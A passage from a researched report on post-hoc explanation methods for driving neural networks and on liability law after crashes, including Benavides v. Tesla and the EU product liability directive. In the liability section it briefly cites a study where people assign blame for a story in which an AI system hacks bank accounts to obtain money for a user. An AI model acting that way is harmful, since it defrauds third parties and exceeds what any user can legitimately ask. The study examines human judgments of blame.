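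Even the first result would show only that the false sentence affected the path, not why the backbone generated it. Engineers could edit the images to find out what prompted the sentence, or try post-hoc explanation tools for neural networks.

Until someone runs such a replay, a company should not be able to rely on "slowing for pedestrian" as proof that its software planned carefully, nor should a claimant treat "road is clear" as proof that it did not. The replay must also use the model version that was in the car, because the results for Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 show that the text's influence can change considerably between versions. NVIDIA released a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026.

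## Post-hoc explanation tools, tried on a simulated car that crashes

Many driving models produce no text that engineers could edit, so researchers have built post-hoc explanation tools, which compute an explanation of a decision afterwards. Some tools run the model on altered scenes and compare the results, while others need its weights. Two studies tried a method called actual causality on a simulated car that a neural network steered into obstacles. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) looked for obstacles that were enough to reproduce a crash. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) looked for obstacles whose removal would have prevented it. Other tools would give different answers for the same crash, even when each works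 as intended.

### Actual causes

A common test of causation is whether an event would have happened without the suspected cause. This "but-for" test can miss causes when there are several candidates, and Elimelech and colleagues give two standard examples. In the first, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. In the second, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match alone would have started the fire, so both matches fail the test, like the two commands in the Audita example.

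Actual causality, a theory developed mainly by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, lets the person applying the test hold some other facts fixed or change them. Roughly, X is an actual cause of an outcome φ if both occurred and

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

M is a model of what depends on what, u is the background situation, and ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in that situation. The square brackets contain an intervention, which sets X to a different value x′ and some other variables W to the values w. ¬φ means that the outcome does not occur. X must also contain no unnecessary variables.

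For the fire, W is whether the other arsonist drops a match. If he doesn't, the first arsonist's match decides whether there is a fire, so each arsonist is a cause. For the bottle, W is whether Billy's rock hits it, which is held at "no" because his rock never hit it. With that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw. The theory also limits the values W may take. Otherwise Billy's throw would count as a cause, because it would have mattered if Suzy had not thrown.

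The theory deals with single past events, so it suits an investigation better than statistical methods that estimate how often one kind of event leads to another.

### From a recorded crash to an explanation

The simulated car drives along a track with circular obstacles in an open-source program called LiteRacer. A neural network receives the current steering angle and lidar images of the track, and controls the car's acceleration and steering. Its developers trained it to reach the end of the track without colliding. Elimelech and colleagues used a search program to find 32 scenes in which the car crashed, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles.

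They did not examine the network. Instead, they gave each obstacle a switch, set to 1 if the obstacle was on the track and 0 if they had removed it. The outcome O was 1 if the car crashed into the same obstacle as in the original run, and 0 otherwise. With u₀ for the empty track, a set of obstacles S is a sufficient explanation if

(M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1](O = 1)

In words, the car crashes into the same obstacle when only the obstacles in S are on the track. Yaacov and colleagues added the necessary explanation. With u₁ for the original scene, it is a set N for which

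(M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0](O = 0)

This means that the same crash no longer happens when the obstacles in N are removed. Both definitions also require that no smaller part of the set meets the same condition.

Elimelech and colleagues added two rules for explanations involving moving vehicles. An explanation may include only obstacles that the car's sensor detected, since an obstacle beyond the crash site cannot have affected the steering. After other obstacles are removed, the car must also hit the same obstacle as in the original crash. In one of their scenes, the car still crashed after they removed an obstacle, but it hit a different one, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

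In an example from Yaacov and colleagues, the car hits obstacle 6. They reran the scene with different obstacles present.

| Scene | Does the car hit obstacle 6? |
|---|---|
| Original | Yes |
| Only obstacles 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only obstacles 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Original without obstacle 3 | Yes |
| Original without obstacles 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary explanation. Like the arsonists' matches, either can help cause the crash without the other. Testing one obstacle at a time would miss this, as it would with the conditions in the Philadelphia crash.

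Removing obstacle 6 also prevents the crash, but only because it is the obstacle the car hits. Yaacov and colleagues therefore kept the obstacle that the car hit in their main tests and looked for other causes. An investigator of the near-miss at the crossing would likewise keep the pedestrian, because removing her would prevent the near-miss without explaining it. Removing a parked van or low sun might show why the car did not brake.

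### The cost of the search

Each extra obstacle doubles the number of possible scenes, from 64 with six obstacles to 32,768 with fifteen. Elimelech and colleagues compared an exhaustive search of the observed obstacles with a guided one. The guided search first removes random groups of obstacles and notes which removals change the outcome. It uses these results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, a measure similar to Audita's:

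1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it)

The search then adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, after which it removes any that aren't needed to reproduce the crash. The table shows medians for a guided search that uses 200 runs to rank the obstacles.

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search |
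|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search saved work only in the more crowded scenes. Without its last step, a search that used 100 runs for the ranking needed only 109 runs in total with 15 obstacles, but its typical explanation contained nine or ten obstacles when three were enough.

Yaacov and colleagues tested necessary explanations on 1,500 crashes, using 15 kinds of track in LiteRacer and a more detailed simulator, MetaDrive. Each scene had 15 to 19 obstacles. The guided search took 52 to 2,305 runs and the exhaustive search took 159 to 3,169, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. The guided search always took fewer runs, but in MetaDrive the difference was sometimes trivial, such as 324 runs instead of 340.

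They also used necessary explanations to find the smallest change to a scene that would avoid the crash. With 400 runs for each crash, this took about 7 to 27 minutes on a server. In LiteRacer, the method always succeeded, but so did random changes. Compared with random changes, the method usually produced scenes closer to the original, and it succeeded more often in MetaDrive.

A detailed reconstruction of a real street would run more slowly. If each run took two minutes, 400 runs would take about 13 hours on one computer, which is practical for an inquiry into a fatal crash. But both studies rest on the assumption that the same scene always produces the same drive. A model that chooses partly at random may crash in only some runs of a scene, so engineers would have to repeat each run. Twenty repeats would mean 8,000 runs, or about 11 days on one computer, though several computers could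 share the work.

### What a list of obstacles can establish

A necessary explanation guarantees only that the car avoids the original crash. Without obstacles 1 and 3, the car might hit something else, and the outcome would still count as changed. Anyone who wants to show that the crash was preventable should therefore check that the car completes the altered drive safely.

One crash can also have several correct explanations. An operator might emphasise one that includes an unusual object, while a claimant might emphasise one that consists of ordinary traffic. An expert should have to disclose every explanation the search found and how much of the search was completed.

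Elimelech and colleagues also hold the track's shape and width constant, so every explanation implicitly depends on both. Their model treats obstacles as independent, which works for objects on a test track. But on a street, removing a parked van might change where a pedestrian walks.

Like a replay, the method does not explain the computation inside the network. Engineers can still learn more about the failure by keeping obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place and varying the rest. If the car hits obstacle 6 in most of the new scenes, the network probably has a general weakness with that arrangement. Engineers could also run an earlier release of the software to see whether an update introduced the weakness.

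### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel xᵢ,

|∂y / ∂xᵢ|

which is how much an output y, such as the steering command, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This normally requires the network's weights.

For the simulated crash, a heat map would colour the lidar image from a single moment. In the last image before impact, the brightest area might well be obstacle 6. If obstacles 1 and 3 had affected the car's course earlier and were already behind it, they would not appear on that map. An investigator would need maps from several moments and still have to decide which moment mattered.

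The map can also miss an obvious influence. Suppose braking is y = min(1, x), where x measures the evidence of an obstacle and 1 is full braking. At x = 3, slightly weaker evidence would not change the braking, so the gradient is zero and the obstacle stays uncoloured. Yet without the obstacle, x would be 0 and the car would not brake.

Larger changes to the image avoid this problem. *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars* (Kim and Joe, 2022) compares a network's internal responses to an original image with its responses to altered versions, to find which parts of the image it needs to tell categories apart. Elimelech and colleagues describe ReX, a tool that applies actual causality to images to find a minimal set of pixels that reproduces the network's original answer.

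Altered images pose a problem because they may be unlike anything in the network's training data. If engineers cover a pedestrian with a black rectangle, the car might brake for the rectangle. In a lidar image, black could mean open road. Removing an object from a simulation gives a more natural scene, if the simulation is realistic.

Some heat maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, still produced similar-looking maps, partly because they picked out edges in the image. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Binder and colleagues replied in 2023 that the check is an unreliable way to rank methods, since even a partly randomised network keeps some of its response to the image. The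 check is still an easy precaution for an expert who has the weights. If a map looks the same after the weights are randomised, the expert should not use it to explain a crash.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide an outcome among the factors that contributed to it. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s for sharing the gains from cooperation. For factor i among n factors, the value is

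φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other factors, and v(S) is the outcome when only the factors in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The formula therefore averages the change in outcome when factor i is added, over every order in which the factors can be added one at a time.

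In a simplified version of the simulated crash, the three factors are obstacles 1, 3 and 5. Obstacle 6 is always present, and the car hits it if obstacle 5 is present with 1 or 3. The value v is 1 for a crash and 0 for no crash.

| Order in which the obstacles are added | Obstacle that completes the conditions for a crash |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 5 | 5 |
| 1, 5, 3 | 5 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 5 |
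| 5, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 3 |

Obstacle 5 makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is ⅔. Obstacles 1 and 3 each get ⅙.

The degree of responsibility weights the obstacles differently from Shapley values. Removing obstacle 5 alone prevents the crash, so its responsibility is 1. Obstacles 1 and 3 have to be removed together to prevent it, so each has a responsibility of ½. Obstacle 1 therefore counts half as much as obstacle 5, compared with only a quarter as much under Shapley values.

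Both calculations are correct. Shapley values average over every combination of obstacles, including nearly empty tracks, while the degree of responsibility counts how many obstacles must be removed to prevent the original crash. Two experts could therefore agree about every simulated run and still give a court different percentages. They should report the runs themselves, since neither percentage measures legal fault.

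In a real investigation, the factors might be the car's speed, the glare and a parked van. Someone has to decide what it means for speed to be "absent". If an expert substitutes an average speed, some combinations may be physically impossible, such as a fast car with camera images from a slow one. Taking substitutes from similar recorded drives gives more realistic combinations, but factors that usually occur together can then share credit even if the model responds to only one of them.

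### Policy graphs, and a reason that was missing from the list

A policy graph summarises how a vehicle behaves over many drives. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) argue that most other tools identify what influenced an action without explaining its purpose. They built a graph from 830 scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of city drives of about 20 seconds each. They described each moment using eleven features, such as speed, position in the lane and whether a pedestrian was nearby. Each distinct description became a node, and the links recorded how often each action led from one node to another.

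They then wrote a list of possible aims, which they call desires. Letting a pedestrian cross, for example, means braking or stopping when there is a pedestrian near a crosswalk ahead. The intention to fulfil a desire d from a state s is

I_d(s) = sum of the probabilities of all paths from s that fulfil d

If the value was at least 0.5, they attributed the intention to the vehicle. They could attribute at least one intention 75.7% of the time, and estimated a 92.0% chance that the vehicle would then fulfil it. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk appeared only 1.0% of the time, and the vehicle had an estimated 83.6% chance of fulfilling it.

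These figures are averages, but Montese and colleagues also examined one near-conflict in detail. A car was completing a lane change when another vehicle moved into its path without signalling, and the car braked almost to a stop. Shortly before, the intention to keep in the lane was 0.993 in the graph. When the car had almost stopped, the strongest intention was to change lanes to the right, at 0.589.

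The researchers then queried the graph to find out why the car braked at that moment. The result was that braking furthered the intention to change lanes to the left, with a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. Anyone watching would conclude that the car braked to avoid a collision, but the graph could not return that reason because avoiding obstacles was not on the list of desires. Montese and colleagues acknowledge the omission and suggest adding obstacle avoidance to the list.

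The map caused another error. The car began its lane change earlier than the graph indicated, and the researchers traced the discrepancy to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map. Their data also lacked the colour of traffic lights, so they treated every light as red.

For the simulated crash, researchers would first need to record many drives by the same network. The graph might then show that the car usually steers left when an obstacle is close on its right, and that it did so here too. This would help show whether the crash followed a habit or was exceptional. The graph would not identify obstacles 1 and 3 unless the features distinguished them. It also would not depend on how the network worked, since the method produced intentions for the human-driven nuScenes cars in the same way as it would for a neural network.

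### Probes and sparse features

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one kind of information in a network's internal values. For the simulated car, researchers could label many scenes by whether an obstacle blocked the planned path, record the network's internal values in each, and train a probe to predict the label from those values. If the probe's output stayed low before the crash, the network might not have represented obstacle 6 as blocking the path. If the output was high, the fault would more likely lie in how the network used that information.

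A low probe output may mean only that the probe is poor, and a high one shows that the information was present but not that it affected the steering. To test that, engineers would have to change the internal values that the probe responds to and check whether the car steers differently.

Probes find only what researchers have chosen to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which Motzkus and Bernhard used on a driving model, instead extract features first, and people name them afterwards. On the simulated car, a sparse autoencoder might reveal a feature that nobody had anticipated, such as one for narrow gaps.

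### Motional's car with built-in concepts

All these tools examine a finished network. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional instead changed the driving software so that it had to make its final choice using named concepts. They called the system the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net.

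Motional's original planner received a list of detected objects from a separate perception system. It generated 146 candidate trajectories and computed an internal summary zᵢ for each one. A final layer R turned the summary into a score, which was higher for trajectories that resembled human driving, and the car followed the trajectory with the highest score. CW-Net replaced that final layer with two new ones:

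cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

rᵢ′ = R′(cᵢ)

C converts the summary into values for eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". R′ computes the new score rᵢ′ from these values alone. The researchers trained C on labelled scenes. They also trained the system to choose the same trajectories as the original planner, keeping the earlier parts unchanged. In simulation, the new version drove almost exactly as well as the old one.

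On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. But CW-Net showed a rising probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place and the probability rose in much the same way, which ruled out the cone. The test also made the false detection a good explanation of the stop, because the score depended only on the concept values.

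In another test, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Later analysis found that the planner was not configured to receive cyclist data. It had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* notes that the driver had assumed the car stopped because it detected the cyclist. An investigator with only video might have made the same mistake.

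The low probability was a useful warning in that case, but it would be weak evidence alone. CW-Net scored close to zero at recognising cyclists in general, so a low reading was likely whether or not a cyclist was present. The planner's configuration, which people had written and could read, settled the matter.

### Whether the named concepts mean what their names suggest

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the concept values are the only input to the final layer. This is an advantage over a probe, whose output the planner does not use. However, the network learns to produce the value labelled "close to cyclist", and that value may also carry other information, a problem researchers call leakage. De Santis, who works on another concept-based system, told MIT News that "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of."

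CW-Net's results give some reason to suspect leakage. Its average accuracy at classifying concepts was 54%, and its average precision was 23%, meaning that when it reported a concept, the concept usually did not apply. Yet it reproduced the original planner's driving almost exactly, which would be surprising if it relied on these labels alone. Small differences between the concept values probably also carry information about which trajectory is better. Engineers could test this by rounding the values or changing one by hand, then checking whether the planner's choices change as the concept's name would suggest.

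Kenny and colleagues consider low accuracy useful because it can reveal what the planner fails to distinguish. That is reasonable for engineers looking for faults, but an investigator needs more certainty about a single reading. With a precision of 23%, a reported concept needs further testing.

The main evidence for one of the track cases also came from a different design, in which the concept classifier was a probe that ran alongside the original planner and had no influence on its choice. The car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone, and the display indicated that it was "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved it away from some parked cars, it drove on. Motional's statement that the system's concepts "aren't just educated guesses" fits the main design better than the probe. The driver's test still supports the explanation, though moving the car changed its position as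 well as its distance from the parked cars.

Even a reliable concept value explains only the last part of the decision. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that CW-Net cannot explain why it classifies a concept as applying. In the traffic cone case, CW-Net did not show why the planner detected a vehicle on an empty stretch of track.

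After viewing CW-Net's explanations for the track incidents, 8 of 9 Motional staff and 27 of 30 members of the public gave a better account of the car's behaviour. In a further study of 100 people, the explanations improved their understanding of surprising events on public roads in Las Vegas. A human was driving there while CW-Net ran in the background, so the concepts did not control the car.

The approach may be harder to apply to end-to-end models. Motional's planner received a list of objects that another system had already identified, while an end-to-end model works from raw sensor data. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) warns that methods with fixed concepts do not handle inputs that change over time, which can lead models to learn misleading associations. Kenny and colleagues expect their approach to work on end-to-end and vision-language-action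 models, but have not yet shown this on a car. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers describe the system as a proof of concept.

### How access limits the choice of tool

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by how much of the system the investigator can access. Black-box access covers only the system's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. Grey-box access adds logs and settings, and white-box access adds the weights and training data. They note that real cases often fall in between. The table applies their scheme to a driving model.

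| Access | Tools an investigator could use | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Policy graphs from recorded drives, or tests on an imitation of the model | Low |
| Partial | Comparison of logs, and replay of the parts the investigator can run | Medium |
| Full | Heat maps, probes, sparse features, comparison of weights, and tracing behaviour to training data | Potentially high |

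Actual causality does not fit neatly into one row. Yaacov and colleagues describe their method as suitable for black boxes because it does not need the weights, but someone must run the exact model hundreds of times on scenes the investigator chooses. A regulator with only a video and a crash report cannot do that. The developer could run the tests for the regulator under supervision, as with a replay. Shapley values would need the same arrangement.

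An investigator who cannot run the model might train an imitation of it and examine that instead. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that there is no established way to state how uncertain the conclusions are. The imitation may match the original in ordinary traffic but differ in the rare scene that led to the crash. A correct explanation of the imitation may therefore not apply to the original, as with Waymo's teacher and student models.

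Full access does not make every tool reliable either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that internal techniques are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently, and they recommend treating the results as indicators rather than automatic proof of cause. Their ranking is a sensible starting point, but nobody has yet tested their workflow across real investigations. Running the right model a hundred times with objects removed could give better evidence than a heat map made with its weights, because the runs directly test what changes the car's behaviour.

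Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record that links an action to the model version and settings that produced it. With such a record, investigators could confirm that they applied an explanation tool to the version that was driving.

Built-in concepts could give outsiders some readable evidence without access to the model's weights. If a car saved CW-Net's ten values for every candidate trajectory, at four bytes each and ten plans a second, thirty seconds of driving would take less than 2 MB. A regulator could read these values the way the NTSB read the labels in Uber's log. But the regulator would also need the developer's test results, to know how often each concept is wrong, and evidence that the car's planner used the recorded values.

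## Liability law: proving fault or defect when the model cannot be read

Explanation tools and replays can help engineers repair a car, but a court only has to decide whether someone owes money to the people who were hurt. Under fault-based rules, an injured person has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the injured person does not have to show carelessness, but normally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Neither rule necessarily requires an account of how a neural network reached its output, and in *Benavides v. Tesla* a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash without one.

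### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h) while the software kept steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

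The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had shown McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake while he overrode its speed limit. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert. The car recorded no cause for the abort. At 62 mph, a car travels about 46 metres in 1.65 seconds but needs about 48 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so even a driver who braked instantly at the alert could not have stopped in time.

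This software predates the use of large multimodal models in cars. It listed objects separately, rather like the software in Uber's test car, so the case does not show how a court would handle an end-to-end model. But even with this software, nobody established why Autopilot aborted, and the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic emergency braking.

### Crash data that Tesla said it could not find

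The plaintiffs spent years trying to get the car's record of the crash. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts and is strongly critical of Tesla, gives this account. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and vehicle data, received confirmation and deleted its own copy. A police investigator asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to put in it. Tesla then sent call logs and the owner's manual, but not the file. When the investigator took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, a technician told him its data were corrupted.

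In late 2024 the court let outside experts copy the computer's memory in full. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), quoting the Washington Post, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers took the copy to a hacker known as greentheonly. Within minutes he found the key data, which had been marked for deletion, and proof that Tesla had received the file. The plaintiffs then obtained Tesla's server records, and Tesla produced the original.

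Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company had been "clumsy" and had not known that it still had the file, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. He also argued that Tesla had no motive to hide data that put most of the blame on McGee. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) wrote that the judge had rejected the accusation of bad faith and found no prejudice to the plaintiffs. By that account, Electrek went further than the court when it accused Tesla of lying. But both sides accept that the file existed all along, so better methods for reading neural networks would not have produced it any sooner.

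The recovered data showed that Autosteer was controlling the car, that McGee had not braked or steered, and that the car had issued no "Take Over Immediately" alert. The data also included a map entry that marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, but the car had still let him use it there.

### How the jury could find a defect

Claims Journal (2025) reported that the plaintiffs took two claims to trial, defective design and failure to warn, after the judge refused to end the case. Under Florida's two tests, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Plaintiffs need expert witnesses to prove a design defect, and the jury must judge the design by what was technically possible when the company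 made the product.

Both tests concern how the product behaves and how else its makers could have designed it, so the plaintiffs could build their case from documents, logs and testimony.

| What the plaintiffs alleged | Evidence on the point |
|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for | The owner's manual, which restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, and the map entry |
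| Autopilot did not keep drivers attentive | 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in McGee's three months of ownership, after which he often stopped, shifted into park and back, and switched Autopilot on again |
| The car should have warned him or braked | The list of detected objects and the absence of an audible alert |
| Tesla's warnings were inadequate | The name "Autopilot", a manual that owners could read only on a screen, and public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk |

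The allegation about braking comes closest to being about the network, because the car detected the Tahoe and did nothing. But Tesla's answer was also about design, and the two sides could argue about it without examining the network's weights. Tesla said that its emergency braking covered only objects in the car's lane, and that no car in 2019 could have braked for a vehicle parked off the road. One of the plaintiffs' experts, the engineer Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have come on.

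On warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the jury instead had to consider whether people would recognise the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, and even a small share of drivers can cause many crashes.

Causation was harder to prove because it depended on the driver's state of mind. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. Missy Cummings, a safety researcher who testified for them, had conceded before the trial that nobody could know whether he would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot. Replaying the software could not have answered that question. Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out the possibility that he would have used his phone anyway.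 They needed evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the harm, and a crash can have several such factors.

### One third of the blame

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's compensation payments as $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Each payment is 33% of the losses the jury found. According to Tesla's motion, jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, which makes Tesla's share $23.1 million. They also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so more than four-fifths of the total was meant to punish Tesla rather than compensate for losses.

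No formula produces a figure such as 33%, but experiments suggest what may influence it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people a story in which a user asks an AI system for money and it hacks bank accounts. When the system had chosen the method, people rated its causal role at about 80 on a 100-point scale and the user's at about 51. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 82 for the user and 62 for the system. Bank fraud is very different from driving, but the Florida verdict is consistent with these results, since McGee had chosen the speed and was supposed to be watching. Jurors might well put more of the blame on a system that drives unsupervised.

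The division of fault mattered less to Benavides' family than it would have to McGee if he had sued Tesla. Marquette University Law School points out that in most states, a driver with McGee's share of the blame would collect nothing, because he was more at fault than the company.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, and she refused in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with other business groups in support of Tesla, argues that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety feature without adding others. It also warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and be hit from behind. This is a fair objection to the braking theory, but it is less convincing against the claim that Tesla should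 have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, because Tesla concedes in its motion that one rival system did so in 2019. That system, however, let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would leave about $128 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in the summer, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

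### What the new EU directive changes

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law, partly to deal with unreadable software. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so both the carmaker and the developer of a driving model can be liable. The injured person does not have to show that either was careless. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainability matters* that a product is defective in EU law if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its presentation, foreseeable use and when it left the manufacturer's control.

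The old law also imposed strict liability, but claimants rarely used it. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 court cases in 25 member states from 2000 to 2016, or roughly one per country per year. They attribute this largely to the cost of litigation, which rises with the product's complexity.

Under the new directive, a claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrets do not block disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees them. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may matter when the evidence is a hard disk full of sensor data.

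The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the directive requires courts to presume a defect in some situations, and these correspond fairly closely to the three obstacles investigators face.

| Obstacle | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| The company withholds the records | The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered |
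| The car never made the records | The court can presume a defect if the law required the product to log its operation and it had no means of doing so |
| Nobody can read the computation | The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely |

Courts also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If a claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, courts presume that the defect caused it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

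The rule on excessive difficulty is the one written for neural networks. The directive's preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants have to argue that the difficulty exists but do not have to prove it, because proving it would also require explaining the system. They must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. The directive does not quantify "likely", so national courts may require different degrees of probability. The change could be large in a country like Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact and a balance of probabilities is not enough.

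The directive covers missing records less well. If no law required a car to store its planned trajectory, the absence of that record does not by itself create a presumption, though the claimant could still argue that it makes proof excessively difficult.

The difficulty of reading a model's computation could also help a manufacturer avoid liability. The manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. A developer might argue that nobody could have found a weakness among billions of weights. This argument should fail if a reasonable set of test scenes would have revealed the fault, because engineers usually find such weaknesses by testing a model's behaviour.

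Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025, but some governments usually miss such deadlines. Delay would hurt claimants. A directive does not itself create duties between private parties, so until a country has its own law in force, an injured person there cannot rely directly on the new presumptions against a carmaker. Judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

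### A pedestrian hit by a vision-language-action car

A hypothetical crash shows how the two systems differ. In March 2027, a new car whose automated driving system runs on a vision-language-action model hits a woman on a marked crossing at 40 km/h and breaks her hip. A street camera shows that she stepped onto the crossing two seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. With half a second to respond and braking at 8 m/s², the car could have stopped in about 13 metres. The car's log contains the sentence "crossing clear, continuing" and a planned trajectory at a constant 40 km/h.

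| Question | Florida | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Was the car defective? | She must prove it, with an expert | She must prove it, unless the court presumes it |
| Did the defect cause the injury? | She must show that it was probably a substantial factor | She must prove it, unless the court presumes it |
| What if nobody can explain the model? | The burden of proof stays with her | The burden can shift to the company |
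| What if another person was also at fault? | The company pays only its own share | The company owes her the full amount and can seek repayment from the other person |

In Florida, she could argue that an ordinary consumer expects a driverless car to stop for a person in plain view on a crossing. The video and the stopping distance support this without depending on the model. Her expert could also propose an alternative design, such as a separate emergency-braking system that does not rely on the model, and run it on the recorded sensor data to see whether it would have braked. The cost of experts may be a greater obstacle for her than the difficulty of interpreting the network. In the Tesla case, the possible damages were large enough to pay for years of work.

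A claim based on fault would be riskier because she would have to show that the company had been careless, for example by skipping tests at crossings or ignoring earlier near-misses. Internal emails and test reports might prove that. But if the company had tested thoroughly and still missed the weakness, she could lose even though the car hit her.

In an EU country that has adopted the directive, the video would probably make her claim plausible, and the court could order the company to disclose the log, the sensor data and its test results. She could argue that driving into a visible pedestrian is an obvious malfunction. If that failed, she could rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, using the stopping distance as evidence that a defect was likely. The company would then have to rebut the presumption, and it could not do so just by saying that nobody knows why the model kept going.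 It might show that a parked van had hidden her from the car's cameras until too late, which the street camera would not reveal.

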